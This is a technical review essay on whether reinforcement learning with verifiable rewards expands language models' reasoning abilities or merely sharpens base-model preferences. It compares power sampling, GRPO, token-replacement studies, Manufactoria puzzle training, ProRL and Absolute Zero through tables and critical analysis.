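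*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* defines PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with at most T rounds of interaction per attempt. With T = 0 it is ordinary pass@k. The paper tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool that looks through ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. It trains one version with GRPO on 200 questions, using a reward for exactly correct answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions.

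The "comparison" questions in the table require two independent searches, and the "bridge" questions require two searches, the second of which depends on the first. Mathematics problems, attempted without the tool, served as a control. Each category had 100 test problems, and the table counts how many a model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to 5 rounds each.

| Category | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
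|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The widening lead, which runs against the pattern in mathematics, came from the bridge questions and rests on only six changes, five gains and one loss. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling the two search categories gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The starting model also had only 64 attempts at each question, so its true success rate on a "gained" question could have been as high as 4.6%.

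Supervised fine-tuning did worse on the bridge questions, with 3 gained and 7 lost. It had narrowed the model's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model tried about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the GRPO model about 46 and the supervised model about 15. The supervised training examples were only 200 scripted searches. In the earlier mathematics experiments, supervised training had widened the range of problems a model could solve, so the effect depends on what the examples contain.

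Both the GRPO model and the starting model stopped improving appreciably after two rounds of interaction, but the GRPO model levelled off higher, so extra rounds did not account for its lead. The GRPO model's search queries were more predictable to the starting model (a perplexity of 2.07) than its reasoning about the results (3.08), which suggests that training changed how the model used what it found more than what it searched for. But swapping searches and reasoning between the two models gave differences of 1.3 and 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

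The researchers define a model's "capability boundary" as the set of problems it could solve with unlimited attempts, which can hardly grow in a softmax model. They measured only the problems solved within 64 attempts, and they attribute the gain to GRPO shifting probability toward search strategies the starting model already used. If so, the expansion came from sharpening, and the starting model should eventually catch up with more attempts. At 64 attempts, however, the gap between the starting and trained models was still the widest in the experiment.

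## Whether sharpening alone reproduces the gains of training

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, then sharpening the base model directly, without a verifier or training, should give the same gains. Researchers began testing this in late 2025. The test covers only sharpening that favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability. A verifier favours correct answers, including improbable ones, and can do so without expanding the model's accessible support. If RLVR outperforms direct sharpening, favouring probable answers can't fully explain its gains, but favouring correct ones still might.

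### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sharpens a base model by sampling whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's probability under the base model and α = 4. In the four-answer example, this raises the probability of the most probable answer from 40% to 72.3%.

Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model, but one token at a time. A temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales. Karan and Du prove that this does not produce the power distribution. Low-temperature sampling weighs a candidate token by adding up the probabilities of all the answers that could follow it and raising the total to the power α. The power distribution raises each answer's probability to the power α before adding, so it gives more weight to a token that leads to one very probable answer than to a token with the same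 total probability spread over many improbable ones.

Low-temperature sampling and sampling from the power distribution can give very different results. In the earlier example, "Since" is the more likely first word, but the most probable complete answer starts with "Let". With α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks "Let" only 16% of the time, because that choice depends only on the first token's probabilities. Sampling from the power distribution picks "Let" 99% of the time.

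Drawing exactly from the power distribution would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid this sum by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities.

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything from that position to the end of the block.
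3. The algorithm keeps the rewritten text with probability min(1, R) and otherwise restores the old text. R is p(new)^α / p(old)^α, multiplied by the chance of rewriting the new text into the old one and divided by the chance of the reverse.
4. After ten rewriting attempts, the base model adds another block, and the algorithm repeats the attempts on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

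When the base model rewrites at its ordinary temperature, R simplifies to (p(new)/p(old))^(α − 1). With α = 4, the algorithm always keeps a new text that is more probable than the old one, and keeps one that is half as probable with probability 1/8. With enough attempts the result is a true draw from the power distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. At ten attempts per block, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

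### The first results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on three small models. The GRPO training used only MATH problems. The tests included MATH-500 and HumanEval, a set of programming problems written to test Codex.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
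| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Base model | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovered 25.2 of the 28.9 points that GRPO added on MATH-500, while low temperature alone recovered 19.4. On the programming problems, which GRPO training had not included, power sampling scored higher than GRPO for all three models. Its largest lead, 59.8 points with Phi-3.5, is due more to a poor training run than to sampling, since GRPO barely improved that model on MATH-500 and made it worse at programming.

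Power sampling also solved more MATH-500 problems than GRPO whenever each had more than one attempt, and it matched the base model when given many attempts. The comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts, but each power sampling attempt takes about nine times as much computation. Karan and Du also scored GRPO's answers with the base model and found them concentrated where its probabilities were highest, as expected under the sharpening view. But the two Qwen models solve half of MATH-500 on the first attempt, so these results don't show what happens on problems the base model rarely solves.

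### Likelihood and correctness in one framework

Mittal and colleagues compared the two signals within a single training procedure, so that only the objective differed. The best possible model under their general objective gives each answer a weight of

π^α × exp(r/β)

where π is the base model's probability, r is the verifier's verdict and β sets how little the verdict counts. Removing the verdict leaves the power distribution. They also ran the two extremes, with the verdict as the only signal and with the base model's log-probability as the only signal.

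The table shows single-attempt accuracy on recent competition problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model that had already been post-trained. HMMT is a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling, α = 4, no training | 27.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Trained on log-probability, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
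| Trained on log-probability, end of training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Trained toward the power distribution, α = 1.25, end of training | 35.2% | 28.3% | 15.3% |
| Trained on verdicts, end of training | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

Training on verdicts gave the best result on all three tests and needed no early stopping. Mild sharpening was also stable. It recovered most of the gain on HMMT, half on AIME 2024 and very little on AIME 2025, though one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

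On easier problems, training on verdicts had a small advantage or none. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on MATH-500 after training on verdicts, 65.8% with power sampling, and 69.2% with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.5% after training on verdicts and 46.3% with power sampling.

The power-sampling figures are probably too low. At α = 1 the target is the base model itself, so the sampler should match ordinary sampling, but it scored 7 to 12 points lower on MATH-500 and both AIME tests, which suggests a fault in the implementation. The models that Mittal and colleagues trained toward the power distribution do not depend on the sampler, and they also did worse than models trained on verdicts.

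The collapse toward short answers that ruined the runs trained on log-probability also occurs in the power distribution. Suppose a model writes a reasoned solution 99.9% of the time, spread evenly over 10^29 wordings, and a single short wrong reply 0.1% of the time. Squaring the probabilities gives all the reasoned solutions together a weight of about 10^−29 and the short reply 10^−6, so the sharpened model almost always gives the short reply. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B toward the power distribution with α = 4, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.3% to 19.8%.

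A verdict can prevent this only if it is weighted heavily enough. In the same example with α = 4, the short reply outweighs the reasoned solutions by a factor of about 10^75. With β = 0.01, the verdict multiplies the weight of a correct answer by e^100, or about 10^43, which is too little. With β = 0.0001, the factor is e^10,000, which is more than enough. Accuracy in the experiment was likewise higher with the smaller β, at 65.6% with β = 0.0001 compared with 19.4% with β = 0.01.

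### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical samplers do not reach the power distribution. In their 400-step runs at high α, the Metropolis–Hastings method accepted almost only more probable texts and then got stuck. A faster alternative, sequential Monte Carlo, grows many partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces the rest with copies of those with the highest weights. In a run with 64 partial answers, the 64 finished answers came from only six distinct beginnings.

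They then tried a much simpler procedure, which writes 16 answers in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable answers and replaces the others with copies of them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% with low temperature alone, 70.0% with this procedure and 70.6% with sequential Monte Carlo. The gains attributed to power sampling therefore seem to come from selecting probable text, which is still sharpening by the model's own likelihood.

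To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models directly toward the power distribution, using the log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty weighted to make that distribution the optimum for the chosen α. Compared with low-temperature sampling, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GPQA. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short answers and received no score. The instruction-tuned models had already learned a reasonable answer length, which may have protected them. The samplers avoid this collapse only because they don't fully reach the target distribution.

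Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH-500 at large k, while stronger sharpening lowered it. Some gains in accessible support therefore need no information about which answers are correct. Talwar and colleagues did not include a model trained with RLVR, so their results do not show how far sharpening falls short of that training.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

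In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with models they had trained with GRPO, directly from base models, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Power sampling used its original settings, and every method could generate up to 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
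| | Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

RLVR scored about 10 to 11 points higher than power sampling on MATH-500 and 6 to 14 points higher on AIME. Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RLVR's gain on MATH-500, far less than Karan and Du had found. This is partly because Karan and Du measured gains from a base model sampled at its ordinary temperature, whereas Zhang and colleagues sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, which already captures much of the benefit of sharpening.

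Power sampling also worked poorly on long answers. On AIME, it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition. A better sampler might improve these results, but the runs that trained directly on the target give little reason to expect it to close the gap.

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the source of RLVR's advantage by combining the base and trained models within one answer. At each step, both models compute their most probable next token from the same text. If the two tokens match, the base model samples the next token. If they differ, the procedure uses the trained model's token. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

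| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Replacement with the trained model's tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Replacement recovered 90.5% of RLVR's gain in pass@1 (95% interval, 77% to 109%), although only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. An average response had about 6,200 tokens, so roughly 250 came from the trained model, and the paper's subtitle calls these "a few decisions". Each of these tokens also changes the text that the base model continues from. Responses written this way were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

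Every replacement response began with "Alright", the first word of the trained model's usual opening. Forcing only this word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, mainly because of which tokens the trained model chose. Using the base model's top token at the same places recovered less than a third of that benefit.

The useful choices included more than signs of reflection. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. In one of these responses, the trained model's "Wait" came just after a total and led into a check for double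 counting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR may improve a model's sense of when its reasoning has gone wrong, though they did not test this.

### Where trained and base models differ

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how improbable the borrowed tokens, as a group, were for the base model. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* compares two other base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions of each trained on mathematics or on following instructions. At the tenth of positions where the next-token probabilities had changed most, between 89% and 99% of the trained models' top choices were already among the base model's top three, so training had mostly changed the order of a few likely candidates.

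The changes were largest at the first token of a response, at 10 to 107 times the level in the middle of the text on AIME problems. Training could promote a first token that the base model seldom used. On the same problems, the first token preferred after instruction training had a median rank of 14.5 in one base model and 18 in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. The instruction-trained models tended to state an answer immediately, and they solved fewer mathematics problems in 32 attempts. Forcing them to open with step-by-step reasoning raised the number again in both model families. Some of the drop in pass@k therefore comes from a change in how the model begins its response, and forcing a few opening words can partly reverse it.

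An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so reordering a few likely candidates at each step can make a very rare answer common. Token-level evidence of this kind therefore fits both the sharpening view and the expansion view.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints from successive stages of RLVR. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions to GSM8K problems, and at each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to distinguish correct solutions from corrupted ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random corrupted example above a random correct one, where 0.5 is random guessing. For one type of error the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, and the scores for the other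 types were just as steady. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its reasoning. Their evidence is narrower than that. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the comparison misses the untrained model and any changes during those steps. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% between the first and last checkpoints, which leaves little improvement to explain. A probe also shows that activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses it. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested, too few to support either view.

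### Rewards that have little to do with correctness

According to Talwar and colleagues, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a model's mathematical reasoning can improve even when the reward has only a weak or negative correlation with correctness. The rewards they tested included random ones. The finding became a standard argument for the sharpening view because, if training helps no matter what it rewards, the gain can't come from the verifier's information. Talwar and colleagues also cite work in which training with the model's own confidence as the only reward matched RLVR on the kind of problems the model had trained on.

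If GRPO assigns rewards by coin toss, every rollout has an expected weight of zero after the group's average is subtracted, so the first update favours no answer on average. Any consistent improvement must come from another part of the procedure, such as the limit GRPO places on each update, or from behaviour that almost any change to the model would bring out.

Karan and Du used a GRPO recipe from Shao's group to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lowering the temperature raised this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, so any training that made the model more decisive could have raised its score by a similar amount. There was much less to gain this way on AIME, where Zhang and colleagues found that neither power sampling nor greedy decoding came close to RLVR.

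The later *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan et al., 2026), which Bangera and Gupta cite, instead attributes the effect to memorization shortcuts that RLVR activates. If so, some of the improvement is recall of pretraining material, which would raise scores on old benchmarks without improving the model's reasoning. Neither explanation implies that rewards are unimportant in general. When Mittal and colleagues gave the verdict more weight and held everything else constant, accuracy usually rose and training became more stable.

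### Reweighting by correctness

The power distribution always preserves the base model's ranking of answers, while training on a verifier's verdicts can change it. The experiments on hard problems are strong evidence against the claim that RLVR only strengthens the base model's own preferences. They do not refute Yue and colleagues' claim that RLVR makes the model more often produce correct solutions it could already reach. Such training would beat power sampling wherever the base model's probable answers are wrong and some of its improbable ones are right.

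The models that Zhang and colleagues trained fit this description. On the 120 AIME problems, the Qwen3-4B RLVR model was about twice as accurate as the base model on a single attempt (19.8% against 10.3%), but at 256 attempts the two were about equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%. The replacement procedure solved 67.5% at 256 attempts. Its lead over the RLVR model was larger than chance would readily explain (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model was not (−0.3 to 10.7). The replacement procedure also runs both models at every step, so an equal number of attempts does not mean equal computation.

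## Training on tasks the base model never solved

Ordinary benchmarks are poor tests of whether training expands a model's abilities, because a base model can usually solve most of their problems given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after RLVR. The base model's pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5%, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Stronger evidence has to come from tasks on which the base model fails every time. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built some in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

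### Puzzles in an unfamiliar language

Sun and colleagues started from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The factory has two kinds of machine: pullers, which remove the first symbol and route the robot according to its colour, and painters, which add a symbol to the end. The researchers replaced the drawn factories with a small text language and asked models to write programs in it. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence somewhere, such as BRRR (one blue symbol followed by three reds).

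The puzzles belong to a benchmark called DELTA, which also covers physics simulation, competitive programming, database queries and formal proofs. Manufactoria is the part meant to lie outside any model's training data. Players' solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites, the text language did not exist before the study, and the researchers wrote new puzzles instead of reusing those from the game. Every prompt explains the language and includes a short example, so the model does not have to guess the rules.

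The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. If that figure covers all 100 test problems, the model failed 12,800 times in a row, and its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. A rate of 0.02% would still give a 96% chance of at least one success in 16,384 attempts, the most that Wu and colleagues drew per question. The problems were therefore outside the starting model's accessible support at 128 attempts, but they may not have been at 16,384.

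### From no successes to nearly all

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 HAS problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as the theory predicts when every rollout fails. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved with this partial credit, but the gains levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

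The partly trained model was a good starting point for the pass/fail reward. After the switch, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The increase from at most 0.023% to nearly 100% is at least 4,000-fold. The trained model also solved the 100 test problems, which it had not practised on.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word that originally described small networks which memorise their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones. Here, though, the model was failing on its training problems too. Such a jump does not require a sudden insight. In the table model, REINFORCE changes an answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability, so a rare answer improves slowly at first, and each doubling of its probability takes half as long as the one before. An answer that starts at 0.01% spends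 about half of the total time reaching 0.02%, and only about 1% of it climbing from 1% to 50%. On an ordinary graph, this smooth acceleration looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden rise.

Two changes made the jump happen earlier. The first saved successful answers and mixed up to three of them into later groups of rollouts for the same problem, although the model then converged more slowly. The second added feedback on failed test cases to the model's answer and let it continue writing, which made training less stable. Nemotron-14B also plateaued and then jumped on the HAS puzzles, as did the original model on REGEX, a family in which the tape must match a pattern. On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued past the peak.

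### What people supplied

Nobody showed the model a working HAS program, and it learned only from its own solutions, so this is self-training in the strict sense. People still supplied the language and its explanation, the problems, and the test cases, and they decided to start with partial credit and then switch to pass/fail.

Partial credit for each test passed does not require a known solution, and it gives more information than a single pass/fail verdict. A program that runs but recognises the wrong sequence passes some tests, while one with a syntax error passes none, so the model is rewarded for learning the language before it can solve a puzzle. Partial credit can also stop being useful. If half of the test tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects every tape scores 50% without looking for the sequence. Switching to pass/fail removes the reward for such programs.

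The alternative to partial credit was a curriculum, which depended much more on human judgement. Sun and colleagues trained the model first on the easiest families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practice on REGEX, but its pass rate on HAS stayed low after practice on COMPR, in which the program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. REGEX and HAS both involve matching sequences, whereas COMPR involves arithmetic. Someone who did not already understand what HAS required might well have picked the wrong intermediate family.

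Partial credit did not always work either. PREPEND is a harder family of tasks in which the program must put symbols at the front of the tape, although painters only add them at the end. On these tasks, the partial score rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

The answers printed in the study also help show how new the learned method was. Asked to detect BRRR, the untrained model proposed a finite-state machine, a program whose current state records how much of the sequence it has matched so far. This is the standard textbook approach and the right one. Its program failed because it omitted the keywords that declare each node's type and rejected the robot at the first mismatch. Even with the keywords, it would have accepted only tapes that *begin* with BRRR. The trained model wrote the same kind of machine with the correct keywords, and its program returned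 to the right earlier state after a mismatch.

In this pair of answers, training corrected the details of a method that the model could already name, though one pair can't show what the other answers looked like. This fits the expansion view's arithmetic, in which making several unreliable steps reliable together turns a hopeless task into a routine one. It gives less support to the claim that the model discovered a method absent from its human data. Sun and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning can either sharpen existing skills or discover new strategies, depending on the rewards, the mix of problems and their difficulty.

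### Harder, combined and different problems

A model could also master one family of problems by learning a narrow trick. To test how far the learned skills carried over, Sun and colleagues used a second part of DELTA, in which the model writes a Python function that computes the position of a bouncing object at a given time. They trained the model on 6,000 problems at the lowest difficulty, drawn from six families: a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, a spinning object, several objects and several containers. The untrained model solved some of these problems, so a pass/fail reward was enough from the start. The pass rate on the training problems stayed roughly flat for about 200 steps, then jumped to about 70%.

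| Test problems | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained skills in one problem | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that produce exactly repeating paths | near 0% |

The results on combined skills are the most striking because the untrained model had scored near zero on problems such as simulating a container that both rotates and moves. Sun and colleagues had seen much weaker transfer of this kind in mathematics, in their earlier OMEGA benchmark. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because the model can merge two pieces of a simulation without inventing a new line of reasoning.

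They attribute the failure on repeating paths to the need for a qualitatively different solution. But a program that simulated every collision exactly would need no special method for repeating paths, so the failure may be due as much to inaccurate simulation as to the lack of a new method.

These tests measure transfer and are weaker evidence of expansion than the Manufactoria result. Each score averages four runs, too few to distinguish a problem the untrained model never solves from one it solves in 5% of attempts. At 5%, the untrained model would almost certainly find a solution within 128 attempts.

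### Longer training on a wider mix of tasks

DELTA isolates one family of problems at a time, whereas ProRL, NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model, was trained for a long time on many kinds of problem, which is supposed to enable it to solve new ones. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, started from a version of Qwen-1.5B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the model had already learned from a much stronger one. The training set held about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The reward for a program was the share of test cases it passed, and puzzles and instructions also gave partial credit.

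Several of the recipe's features exist to keep the model's answers varied, because a model that keeps giving the same answer generates no differences in reward to learn from:

- Rollouts used a temperature of 1.2, well above the usual setting, and at lower temperatures training became unstable.
- The limit on each update allowed larger increases in a token's probability than decreases, which helps tokens that were previously unlikely.
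- A small KL penalty held the model near a reference model. When progress stalled or the model drifted sharply, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimizer.
- The training skipped problems on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed.

The last feature means that ProRL, too, learned nothing directly from problems it never solved. Any progress on them had to come through partial credit or through weights shared with easier problems. Training took eight successive runs, and between them the researchers adjusted the recipe by hand. They reset the reference, added data, changed the number of rollouts and, when the model began repeating itself without stopping, added a penalty for repetition. They made these decisions using a validation set drawn partly from the tests on which they later reported results.

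The final model's single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for a different marker. The model often made no meaningful progress on the harder kinds of puzzle. *Scaling Up RL* attributes this to missing skills or background knowledge, which might have to come from further fine-tuning data.

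Single-attempt scores can't show that training expanded what a model can solve. Sun and colleagues summarize a stronger claim, that ProRL extended what the model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, where its starting model did poorly. In an independent comparison, Wu and colleagues found a gap between ProRL and its starting model that persisted to 16,384 attempts on one puzzle, but they also found that, overall, ProRL lost the ability to solve far more questions than it gained.

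### Whether shrinkage comes first

The ProRL team replied to pass@k studies that most of them stopped after a few hundred steps, too early for new abilities to appear. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a theory of why duration might matter. In their account, capability shrinks at first, then expands if training lasts long enough. They consider a model choosing among a common answer with a decent reward, a rare answer with a better one, and a worthless answer. Training first moves probability from the worthless answer to the decent one, while the rare answer gains nothing and may even lose probability. Once the worthless answer has almost disappeared, the decent answer is the worst one left. The rare answer now beats the average each time it turns up, and training begins to move probability towards it.

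The second stage can start late. In the earlier partial-credit example, a fully correct answer started at 5% and lost probability to a nearly correct one. Under the same update rule, it keeps losing probability until the wrong answer is only about a quarter as common as the fully correct one. By then, the fully correct answer may be too rare to appear in a group of 16 rollouts.

The theory also depends on the two good answers earning different rewards. With a right-or-wrong reward, a rare correct answer earns as much as a common correct one, so the reward does not push the model from one to the other. And if the common answer is already correct, the problem counts as solved, so the second stage would add a new solution but not a newly solved problem. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR rewards are normally 1 or 0, and argue that weights inside the algorithm create small differences between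 correct answers. Partial credit fits their account better, because a program that passes most of the tests can be the decent answer and one that passes them all can be the rare better one. In the Manufactoria experiment, however, the model did not move to the second stage under partial credit alone, at least before the researchers changed the reward.

Yao and colleagues then tried a variant of GRPO that learns only from below-average answers and never directly rewards a successful one. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems.

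| Pass@256 | Base model | GRPO | GRPO, below-average answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

The largest gain is on AIME 2025, with 20 problems solved instead of 14, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that penalties on failures can raise pass@256. But with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, the ordinary version solved 18 of the 30 problems and the version restricted to below-average answers solved 16, so it is uncertain how much the restriction helps. MMLU-Pro questions offer up to ten options, so 256 varied guesses will nearly always include the right one. GRPO's lower score there mainly shows that the model had stopped varying its answers.

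None of this demonstrates the two stages in a real training run. That would take a run in which pass@k at large k fell and then recovered. Token entropy fell and then rose under the variant, but it collapsed under ordinary GRPO. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, pass@256 was still falling after 450 steps. ProRL ran for thousands of steps and still had net losses at large k, which are hard to reconcile with a second stage that reliably makes up for the losses in the first.

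ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. They reasoned that small groups of rollouts miss many correct answers, and that training then accidentally makes those answers less likely. In their simulation of a single token choice, large groups eliminated these accidental decreases. The table gives the scores of the continued runs.

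| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The larger groups helped by only one or two points. Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not a fundamental limit. On problems the model almost never solves, larger groups improve the updates but do not make each rollout more likely to find a solution. If each rollout succeeds with probability 0.001, a group of 512 has a 40% chance of containing a success, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16, but 32 groups of 16 contain just as many successes on average. The comparison covers single attempts, so it does not show whether the extra training enlarged the set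 of problems the model could solve at all.

### Problems the model writes for itself

In all these experiments, people chose the problems. If progress depends on a supply of tasks just beyond the model's current ability, as the curriculum results suggest, the supply could run out as models improve. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the reliance on human-chosen problems by having one model write problems and solve them, with a Python interpreter as the verifier.

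Each task involves a program, an input and the output the program produces. The model predicts the output in one kind of task, finds an input that would produce a given output in another, and works out the program from examples in the third. The interpreter runs the proposed program to get the true output, so the answer key does not depend on the model's judgement.

This arrangement lets the model set problems it can't yet solve. For example, it can write a program that multiplies two numbers, run it on 83 and 97 to get 8,051, and then ask for the two factors, which are much harder to find than to check.

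The proposer's reward steers the difficulty. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing when the solver always succeeds or always fails. With n attempts per task and a true success rate of p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

For n = 8, the average reward for a task is highest (about 0.65) when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. It falls to about 0.07 for a task with a 1% success rate, and to zero for one that the solver never solves. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the loop to set problems far beyond the solver's ability. The loop can still reach such problems in stages, because as the solver improves, tasks that once gave no reward begin to give some.

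Zhao and colleagues report that training on these code tasks alone raised average mathematics accuracy by 10.9 points for one 7B model and 15.2 for another. Models trained with RLVR on human-selected programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. These results are good evidence that practice on self-written problems carries over to a different subject, but much weaker evidence that it expands the range of problems a model can solve, since Karan and Du got mathematics gains of that size just by lowering the sampling temperature. To test for expansion, researchers would have to give the base model hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

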